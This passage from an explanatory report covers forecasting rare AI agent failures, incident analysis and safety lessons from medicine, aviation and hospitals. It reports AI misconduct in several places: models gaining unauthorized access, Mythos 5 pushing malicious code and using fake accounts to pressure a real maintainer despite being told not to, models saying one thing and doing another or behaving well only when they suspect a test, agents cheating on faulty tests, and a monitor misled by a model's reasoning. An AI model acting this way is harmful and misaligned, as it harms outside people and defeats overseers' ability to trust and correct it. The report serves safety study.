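The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the relationship in step 4 becomes nearly straight among the highest scores.

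Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. On the line through those two points, −log p shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, the worst in 100,000 about 13% and the worst in a million about 26%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failure would still have good reason to expect one after release.

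Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were tiny.

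The method also worked for a different kind of failure. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no test case had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

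These forecasts assume that real queries resemble the test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined cases where they don't. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. If those prompts differ in kind from the rest, the line fitted to the test describes only the common kinds, and the forecast is too low. On real user prompts labeled as toxic, for all 11 models tested, the method underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

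Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risks. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced the error for one small model by a factor of about three. This method is useful to developers, but a company that buys an agent can't train the model this way.

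Other follow-up work has had encouraging results under easier conditions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated risks on 30% of 7,725 versions of 309 harmful requests and reliably predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. But that group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and probably contained rewordings of the same requests. An ordinary search for extreme failures shows only that they are possible. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a search method that also estimates how likely they are among ordinary prompts, and uses it to find severe overuse of computing resources in 12 models.

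A company that uses an agent could borrow the basic idea. It could run its riskiest test tasks 100 times each in a copy of its system, instead of running 1,000 tasks once each, and record how often the agent tries to delete something. If the agent attempts a deletion in three of 100 runs of a task, the company would probably not have seen the problem in a single run. But these methods forecast only how likely a behavior is, so the company would still have to work out whether the result would be a $150,000 loss or a $10 million one.

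### Precaution and the risks of refusal

When nobody can estimate the worst loss well, some people argue for avoiding it altogether. Taleb and colleagues defend a strict version of this precautionary principle. If an action might cause severe harm across society, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They argue that no benefit can make up for ruin, and that a clean record proves little because the first sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself. They add that doubts about a risk estimate call for more caution, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

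Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing, since every option carries some risk. Slow drug approval protects patients from dangerous medicines but also keeps useful ones from them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook such risks partly because they notice losses from a new technology more than the benefits they forgo without it. He accepts a weaker principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger.

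Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. They reserve their principle for harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. For small-scale nuclear power they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they warn that people who mistake local harm for ruin usually do more damage by overreacting. They treat an individual's decision to "bet the farm" as mostly a matter of personal preference. By their account, a company that endangers only itself therefore falls outside the principle, although its risk of ruin still accumulates over repeated bets.

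Their main example, genetically modified crops, shows how hard the principle is to apply. They put all such crops in the forbidden category, largely because the crops could spread and nobody could rule out disaster. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, remarks that the examples of modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date. Someone who imagines a path to catastrophe still has to show that it is realistic.

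By 2024 Sunstein also defended avoiding the worst case in some situations where nobody can assign probabilities. The decision should depend on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what people give up by avoiding it. If a technology could either gain $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, banning it to avoid the loss would make little sense. If the worst outcome could kill people and they would give up little to avoid it, avoiding it is sensible even if its probability is unknown.

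For a single organization, the precautionary argument is persuasive when a realistic failure would destroy the organization or do irreversible harm to others, the tool runs often enough for a small risk to accumulate, and nothing reliably limits the damage. It is stronger if the benefit is modest. A company with $5 million in reserves has little reason to risk a $10 million loss for $400,000 a year. A failure that could spread from one company's agent to many others comes closer to the kind of ruin Taleb and colleagues mean.

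Sunstein's objection is persuasive when the company can survive the worst realistic loss, when the tool's benefits are large or include preventing harm, or when the old method can also cause rare, severe losses, such as an employee deleting a database. If staff would cause a $10 million loss once in 50 years on average, and the agent would cause one once in 20, withdrawing the agent would still leave a 2% annual risk, down from 5%.

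The company may also be able to reduce the largest possible loss. If tested offsite backups cut it from $10 million to $1 million, the mean loss per deletion would fall to $192,500. At $4 a task, the company would then gain an average of $207,500 a year from the agent instead of losing $242,500, and the agent would be worth keeping as long as the backups cost less than that gain. Backups limit only the losses from deletions, so if the agent can also send the records to outsiders, the company needs a separate safeguard against that.

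## How can an organization tell whether the failure will recur?

Backups reduce the damage from a deletion, but the company also needs to know whether the agent will delete records again. One deletion in 100,000 tasks is consistent with a wide range of failure rates, so counting deletions won't soon show how likely another one is. Engineers can learn more, in less time, by finding out what caused the deletion and checking whether the cause is still there.

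### Wear and built-in faults

Reliability engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A disk drive wearing out is a random failure. Nobody can predict when it will happen, and a new drive solves the problem for years. A systematic failure comes from the design and happens again whenever the same conditions trigger it. If a program deletes the wrong records whenever two customers share an account number, reinstalling it won't help because the new copy has the same fault.

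Physical equipment can fail systematically too. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) describes a 1997 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas, when the drive shaft blew out of a valve and released flammable gas. Valves of that type had already failed in a similar way several times, at Deer Park and at other Shell plants. Replacing such a valve with an identical one leaves the plant with the same risk of failure as before the accident.

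Software doesn't wear out, so nearly all its failures are systematic. This is true of language models too, even though they can respond differently to the same request. Their responses vary because the software usually picks each word or part of a word partly at random, using probabilities the model calculates. The model, its settings and the text so far determine those probabilities. An agent that deletes records in 20% of runs under certain conditions will therefore keep doing so in about 20% of runs until somebody changes the agent or the conditions.

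The overall failure rate is then the product of two numbers. Suppose the agent deletes records only when a login fails while it has access to a powerful token. If that happens in one task in 20,000, and the agent then deletes records 20% of the time, the rate is:

1/20,000 × 0.20 = 1/100,000

This is the observed rate in the records example, but the risk is no longer the same in every task. It is zero in 19,999 tasks out of 20,000 and one in five in the other. If the company connects the agent to a less reliable database and logins fail ten times as often, the deletion rate will rise tenfold even though the agent hasn't changed.

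### From the incident to its causes

An incident analysis typically goes through six steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before repairing anything, engineers save the agent's transcript, its commands, instructions and permissions, the model version and the state of the connected systems. Some logs expire automatically, and the developer may replace the model.
2. **Reconstruct the conditions.** They work out what the agent could see and do at each point before the deletion.
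3. **Find the contributing causes.** For each condition, they ask whether the harm would have happened without it.
4. **Replay the task.** They restore the conditions in an isolated copy of the system and run the agent many times.
5. **Correct the causes.** They may change the agent, its permissions or the systems around it.
6. **Retest.** They repeat the replay, and then vary it.

The third step usually produces several causes. At PocketOS, they included the mismatched credentials, the token on the user's machine, the token's excessive access and a delete command that took effect immediately. An analysis that stopped at "the agent made a mistake" would have missed all four, and people could fix each of them without changing the model.

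Engineers should also search for the same conditions elsewhere, though the first search may miss cases. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found no further cases as serious.

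All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Because the four incidents share a cause, they are statistically closer to one failure than to four independent ones, and correcting the configuration should prevent more of the same kind.

### The risk of a false lesson

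*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) described two ways organizations learn from rare events. They can study an event in more detail, or simulate experience they haven't had, for instance by working through what would have happened if a near miss had gone differently. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) draws on March's work when it advises aviation organizations to treat a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point.

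Measured against all tasks, the deletion is one failure in 100,000. But its details let engineers search the logs for every task in which a login failed and the token was accessible. If they find five, including the one that ended in the deletion, the failure rate under those conditions is one in five. Five tasks is a small sample, but that rate suggests a much more urgent problem.

A detailed story can also persuade people of something false. March and colleagues caution that these methods don't guarantee valid knowledge or agreement on what happened. Suppose the deletion came a day after a manager reworded the agent's instructions. The team blames the new wording, restores the old one and sees no deletions for six months. If deletions happen once a year on average, the chance of six months without one is about 61% even if the wording had no effect. Argyris and Schon cite March's term "superstitious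 learning" for cases like this, in which people assume that one event caused another because it came first.

Agreement on an explanation doesn't prove it is accurate, because the developer, the host and the user organization each benefit from one that blames someone else. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* examined what four parties learned from the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in 1994. Their lessons were more often partly valid and partly shared than fully valid or fully shared. The study still found the conflict between the parties useful, because each paid attention to different aspects of the disaster.

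Organizations also tend to overlook unfamiliar warnings. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study of airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines learned from near misses only if the event belonged to a recognized category that had caused accidents before. A near miss in which an agent finds a stray token and happens not to use it probably meets neither condition.

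### How replay turns one event into a rate

Engineers can test an explanation for the failure by replaying the task with one suspected cause removed at a time and checking whether the failure rate changes. If the agent still deletes records in 20% of runs with the old instructions, but never does so without the token, the team was wrong to blame the new wording.

The same method can test a correction. If the correction had no effect and the agent still failed in 20% of runs, the chance of 14 runs in a row without a failure would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. Fourteen such runs are good evidence that something changed. But they don't show that the agent is safe, because an agent that still fails in 5% of runs has a 49% chance of passing the same test.

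| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

By the rule of three, showing that the new rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean replays, which cost about $1,650 at $5.50 each. With ordinary traffic, the company would need about 300,000 clean tasks, or three years of work, to show that the overall rate was below one in 100,000. The dangerous conditions would arise in only about 15 of those tasks, so the three years would provide about as much evidence on this failure as 15 replays.

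If the conditions arise in one task in 20,000, then 300 clean replays imply an overall rate below one in two million for this particular failure. They provide little evidence about deletions with other causes.

The 20% is also an estimate. If it comes from five failures in 25 replays, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%, and an uncorrected agent would then pass 14 runs more than a third of the time. Ruling out a 7% rate takes 42 clean runs. If the engineers can't reproduce the failure before the correction, clean runs afterwards are no evidence that the correction worked, because the copy may lack the condition that caused the deletion.

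A correction can also be too narrow. An agent told never to delete a storage volume might still overwrite the data on it. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the company had announced a remedy. Engineers should therefore test a correction on variants that change the type of error, the database and the wording of the task, and should not look at some of those variants until the correction is finished.

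### AISI's replay of its own incident

UK AISI used replay to investigate an incident in July 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise, AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

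In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so one obvious explanation was that it hadn't known it was attacking a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by restarting the task just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. A simulator without internet access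 supplied the results of the model's commands. They ran each of ten models 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The replay showed that information about the target made no measurable difference, though someone who had read only the original transcript might have concluded that a clearer briefing would solve the problem.

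A company can't replace a retest by asking its agent whether it would delete the records again, because a model's answers may not match its behavior. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this gap, but only three clearly did when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

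Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, most of them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to complete the attack and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to complete the attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
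| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have clean records, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because obstacles may have stopped it, in which case it might attack in an easier environment. For Opus 5.5, 300 clean runs would normally mean a failure rate below about 1% in such scenarios. But the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, it may behave differently in real use.

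Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on the explanation. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behavior, and they studied only cybersecurity exercises.

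A company's replay can have the same weakness if its test data is obviously fake, such as a database of ten customers all named Test. Engineers should make the replay realistic and check how often the agent mentions being tested, both in the replay and in ordinary work. But they shouldn't dismiss a failure because the agent called the situation a simulation, since Mythos 5 made that claim while it was attacking a real person.

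Some corrections work whether or not the model suspects a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm no matter how the models behave, and internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In the records example, engineers can revoke the agent's permission to delete records and confirm with a few direct attempts that the database rejects the command. Showing that the agent will no longer try to delete anything, by contrast, would take hundreds of runs.

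### Looking for related failures

Revoking one permission may leave other ways to lose the records. To find them, engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list each part of a system, the ways it can fail, the effects and causes of each failure, and the existing controls. Traditionally, they then rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to decide which failures to deal with first.

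| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes customer records | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 | 1 × $150,000 = $150,000 |
| The agent misspells a customer's name | 2 | 7 | 4 | 56 | 1,000 × $5 = $5,000 |

In this example, the product of the ratings puts misspelled names slightly ahead of deletions, which cost 30 times as much in total. The ratings are ordinal, so they show the order of the failures but not how far apart they are. Going from 2 to 9 in severity multiplies the product by 4.5, while the cost of one failure rises 30,000-fold. In 2019, the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the product with a table that gives priority to severity. A company with usable estimates of probability and cost can compare expected losses instead.

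The list is often more useful than the scores. If the deletion showed that the agent could reach a command engineers had assumed it couldn't, they can find every other entry that depends on the same assumption. But FMEA covers only failures somebody has thought of, and it usually treats them one at a time, so two safeguards can both look reliable even though the same fault would defeat both.

### When several checks fail together

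Suppose the company adds two automatic checks on the agent's delete commands, and each misses 1% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, both miss the same command 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats both. The beta-factor model represents this with β, the share of each check's misses that come from a shared cause. If q is the rate at which each check misses:

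Rate at which both miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a tenth of the misses share a cause (β = 0.1), the miss rate for two checks is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, roughly 11 times the rate for independent checks. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third check with the same weakness would only lower the rate to about 0.10%. Lowering β to 0.01 would reduce the rate for two checks to about 0.02%.

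A model that checks a copy of itself may have a high β, because both copies have the same training and may misread an instruction in the same way. At a β of 0.5, the second copy catches only about half of what the first one misses. The checker can also pick up an error from the agent's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A fixed limit on the number of records per command applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

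Engineers can estimate β by planting known errors. Suppose they plant 2,000 wrong delete commands and each of two checks misses 20. If the checks were independent, they would both miss only 0.2 of the commands on average. If they both miss two, β is about 0.1 (2 of 20), though an estimate from two cases is rough.

Agents can also develop a shared cause of failure while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and their instructions forbade cheating to pass it. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those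 that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat didn't fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three further rounds from 30% to 12%.

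Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to an agent that updates customer records. But a company whose agents read each other's work can't assume their errors are independent. It should retest the agents with the shared files they use at work, since testing one agent alone could miss the problem.

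The company should also remove the failed work from whatever the agents read and start the next task in a new conversation. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated.

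## When do drug regulators, aviation authorities and hospitals act on one event?

An organization may have to act before its engineers have finished replays and log searches. Drug regulators, aviation authorities and hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades. In each field, certain events require a response after a single occurrence, though more often an investigation or a warning than a withdrawal.

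### Drugs: rare injuries with a known mechanism

A few cases can be enough to implicate a drug if the injury hardly ever happens without it. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug for a year, and two develop a disease that normally affects one person in a million each year. If the drug were harmless, doctors would expect 0.003 cases, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 220,000. But doctors couldn't tell two extra heart attacks from chance if 1% of similar people have one each year, because they would expect about 30 among the 3,000 anyway.

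Regulators monitor thousands of drugs for links to thousands of diseases, so a few improbable pairs will turn up by coincidence. A known mechanism helps to rule out coincidence by making it more plausible that the drug could have caused the cases, which raises the likelihood ratio. A low background rate of the disease also raises the ratio, because it makes the cases improbable if the drug is harmless.

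Hy's law applies this reasoning to the liver, and lets regulators act before anyone has suffered the injury they fear. The rule takes its name from the physician Hyman Zimmerman. A patient in a drug trial meets it when four things are true:

- The blood contains more than three times the normal upper limit of ALT or AST, enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells.
- It also contains more than twice the upper limit of bilirubin, a yellow waste product that the liver removes.
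- Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when something blocks the bile ducts, is not markedly raised.
- Doctors have ruled out other causes, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

*Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins* explains that a healthy liver can remove far more bilirubin than it needs to, so bilirubin builds up only after extensive damage. Zimmerman observed that 10% to 50% of patients with this kind of injury died of liver failure. As a rule of thumb, a drug causes liver injuries that are fatal or require a transplant at about a tenth of the rate at which it causes Hy's law cases.

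That ratio makes a small trial much more informative. The FDA, the US drug regulator, says in *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) that most drugs that cause severe liver injury do so infrequently. Avigan (2018), in training slides on this guidance, writes that drugs later withdrawn for liver damage may have caused death or a transplant in fewer than one patient in 5,000 or even 10,000. At one in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one such case. Hy's law cases would occur in about one patient in 1,000, so the same trial has a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Reviewers treat one Hy's law case as worrying, and two as strong evidence that the drug will cause liver failure once many more people take it.

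*Biomarkers in DILI* notes that most patients who meet the criteria recover fully. Hy's law therefore predicts a drug's risk better than a patient's outcome. Reviewers can also check a single case against the rest of the trial, because drugs with genuine Hy's law cases have so far also caused milder liver damage in more patients than usual.

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on reports from doctors and patients. They normally use statistical criteria to decide which reports to examine first, such as whether a symptom appears more often with one drug than with others. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) makes an exception for designated medical events, which *Signal management* describes as inherently serious and often related to medicines. EMA reviewers give reports of these events special attention regardless of the statistics. According to RAPS, a professional society for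 regulatory staff, EMA's list of these events had 62 items when the agency released it, including liver failure, blindness and anaphylactic shock. EMA leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, because a single report of one is weak evidence that the drug caused it.

EMA must review any report of a designated event, but it does not have to remove the drug. A European committee assesses the signals that emerge and may take no action, ask for more data, change the product's warnings or urgently restrict its use.

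#### How much evidence came before a withdrawal

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, it lists the best evidence of harm available before the first withdrawal.

| Best evidence of harm | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
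| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |
| Randomized trials | 27 | 6% |
| Non-randomized follow-up studies | 43 | 9% |
| Case reports and similar evidence | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning from a mechanism | 56 | 12% |

Regulators have come to rely less on case reports. Among drugs that were later withdrawn, case reports were the best evidence for 85% of those launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, though that last group contains only 26 drugs.

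The median delay between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal of the drug was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the difficulty of showing that a drug caused the reaction, which also helps explain why 179 of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country. They suggest that regulators consider temporary suspensions or restrictions while formal studies are under way.

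These figures show that regulators often withdraw drugs without a controlled study, but they don't show that regulators are right to do so. The review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how many others had equally alarming case reports, stayed on the market and turned out to be safe.

#### Natalizumab

The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri), a treatment for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004, after a trial in which it reduced relapses by about two-thirds. On 28 February 2005 its manufacturers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two patients in another trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal brain infection, and one had died. The drug later returned to the market.

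Two cases were persuasive because PML almost never occurs in people with healthy immune systems, and doctors had hardly ever seen it in multiple sclerosis. The way natalizumab works was also consistent with the drug causing PML. Many adults harmlessly carry the virus that causes the disease, and natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they would otherwise attack the virus.

During the suspension, researchers reviewed about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials. They found one more case, a patient with Crohn's disease whose death doctors had blamed on a brain tumor. Three cases in about 3,000 people meant a risk of roughly one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment. With so few cases, the true risk could have been from about 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

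In June 2006 the FDA let natalizumab return under a compulsory program. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, only registered centers could give it, and every patient had to enroll. Doctors had to check patients for signs of PML at three months, at six months and every six months after that. Patients could not take it with other drugs that suppress the immune system, because both patients in the original cases had taken it with a second treatment.

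Both decisions were reasonable. In February 2005 nobody knew how many more cases would follow the first two. By June 2006 the risk was still serious, but a patient whose disease was getting worse could weigh it against a large benefit. Doctors later learned from monitoring patients that the risk was much lower for those without antibodies to the virus. They could not have learned this if the drug had stayed off the market.

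### Aviation: one design, many aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines must obey it. One crash can be enough to prompt a directive, because a systematic fault in one aircraft is present in all aircraft of that design. But a directive can require an inspection, a repair or a new procedure without grounding the fleet.

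On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes the cause and the FAA's response. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS.

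Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond to this kind of malfunction. The agency had also concluded that Boeing would have to change the design, but it let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

#### What the risk model assumed

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated what would happen if Boeing never repaired MCAS. In simplified form, their method multiplies three quantities:

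Expected crashes = flights × chance of the fault per flight × chance that the pilots fail to recover

They assumed a fleet that would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years, and pilots who would fail to respond properly in one case out of 100. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and, for every 100 of those people, five others on the ground. The result was more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years. (Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would mean one crash every three years.)

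The estimate depended heavily on the assumed share of pilots who would fail to prevent a crash after a malfunction. If that share is one in 100, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions over the life of the fleet. If it is one in 10, the same 1,500 malfunctions would cause about 150 crashes.

Boeing already had a reason to doubt the figure. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and described the result as "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognize and react to such a malfunction within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. One slow response can't establish a failure rate, but if 99 pilots in 100 respond in time, that pilot's slow response would be surprising.

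The FAA expected a repair by July 2019, and a rough calculation shows why waiting could have looked acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. If all of them had flown for the eight months until the repair, the chance of a crash would have been about 3%, or about 24% if one pilot in 10 failed. Both figures would be higher if the fleet took many years to reach 4,800, because the same 15 crashes would then occur over fewer aircraft-years.

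The Lion Air crash was evidence about how often pilots failed. Airlines had about 240 of the aircraft at the time. Even if all of them had been flying since the FAA certified the design in March 2017, the model's rate would have given only a 4% chance of a crash by then. If one pilot in 10 failed, the chance would have been about 33%, roughly eight times as high. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the model applied to pilots whom the FAA had reminded of the procedure after the crash. But the reminder would have had to improve their performance a great deal to justify the model's rate.

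On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after MCAS activated, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other authorities had done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020.

FAA officials defended the earlier decision. Ali Bahrami, then the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, told a hearing that the agency hadn't known the root cause of the first crash. But he later said in written answers that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and that it had decided on a design change by the time it issued the directive.

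The committee's Democratic majority wrote its report with hindsight, but the projection of 15 crashes comes from the FAA's own analysis. The FAA knew the cause, knew that every aircraft had the same software and expected more crashes without a repair. If another sensor failed, only the pilots could prevent a crash, so the FAA needed better evidence of how pilots would perform before it let the aircraft keep flying.

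### Hospitals: events that should never happen

The term "never event" dates from 2002, when the National Quality Forum, a US patient advocacy group, used it for 27 serious events that hospitals should report. England's National Health Service (NHS) adopted the idea in 2009 with a list of eight. *Never events*, a 2021 report by HSIB, the branch that then investigated safety in the NHS, describes how the definition was tightened from "largely preventable" events in 2009 to "wholly preventable" ones from 2015.

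NHS Improvement's *Never Events policy and framework* (2018) defines never events as incidents that a hospital can wholly prevent because national guidance provides strong protective barriers. One such barrier is a connector that physically cannot deliver a medicine by the wrong route. Each type of event must be able to cause serious harm, have happened before and be easy to recognize. The hospital must fully investigate every occurrence, even if the patient was unharmed.

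The rate of these events does not matter under this rule. If a working barrier makes an event impossible, a single occurrence shows that the barrier was missing or broken, and the next patient may be in danger whether or not the last one was harmed. The policy also tells investigators to look for faults in the system instead of blaming staff. In 2018 NHS Improvement abolished financial penalties for never events because the penalties had encouraged blame.

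The rule makes sense only if the barriers are as strong as described in the definition. HSIB examined ten investigations, covering seven of the 15 types of never event and more than 96% of the cases recorded in 2018/19. It found barriers that were neither strong nor systemic and concluded that these events were not wholly preventable.

NHS England (2024) reached a similar conclusion in its review. It counted barriers as strong if they removed the hazard, replaced it with something safer, or redesigned the equipment or surroundings. Checklists and second opinions did not qualify because they depend on people. By this standard, the three most common never events don't belong on the list. The table combines HSIB's figures for 2018/19 with provisional ones from NHS England (2026).

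| Never event | Main barrier | 2018/19 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the wrong part of the body or the wrong patient | Checks by staff | 207 | 44 |
| Object left inside a patient | Checks by staff | 104 | 20 |
| Wrong implant | Checks by staff | 63 | 13 |
| Patient who needs oxygen connected to air | Removal of the air device | 50 | 2 |
| All types | | 496 | 93 |

The totals are not directly comparable. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* explains that the NHS dropped the removal of wrong teeth from the list in 2021, after experts decided that the barriers against it were too weak. But the fall in oxygen mistakes, from 50 to 8 a year by 2022/23, is too large to dismiss. It followed a national alert that told hospitals to get rid of most of the devices that supply air. NHS England thinks the alert, not the event's place on the list, probably produced the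 improvement. Surgical errors, which had been on the list for longer, continued.

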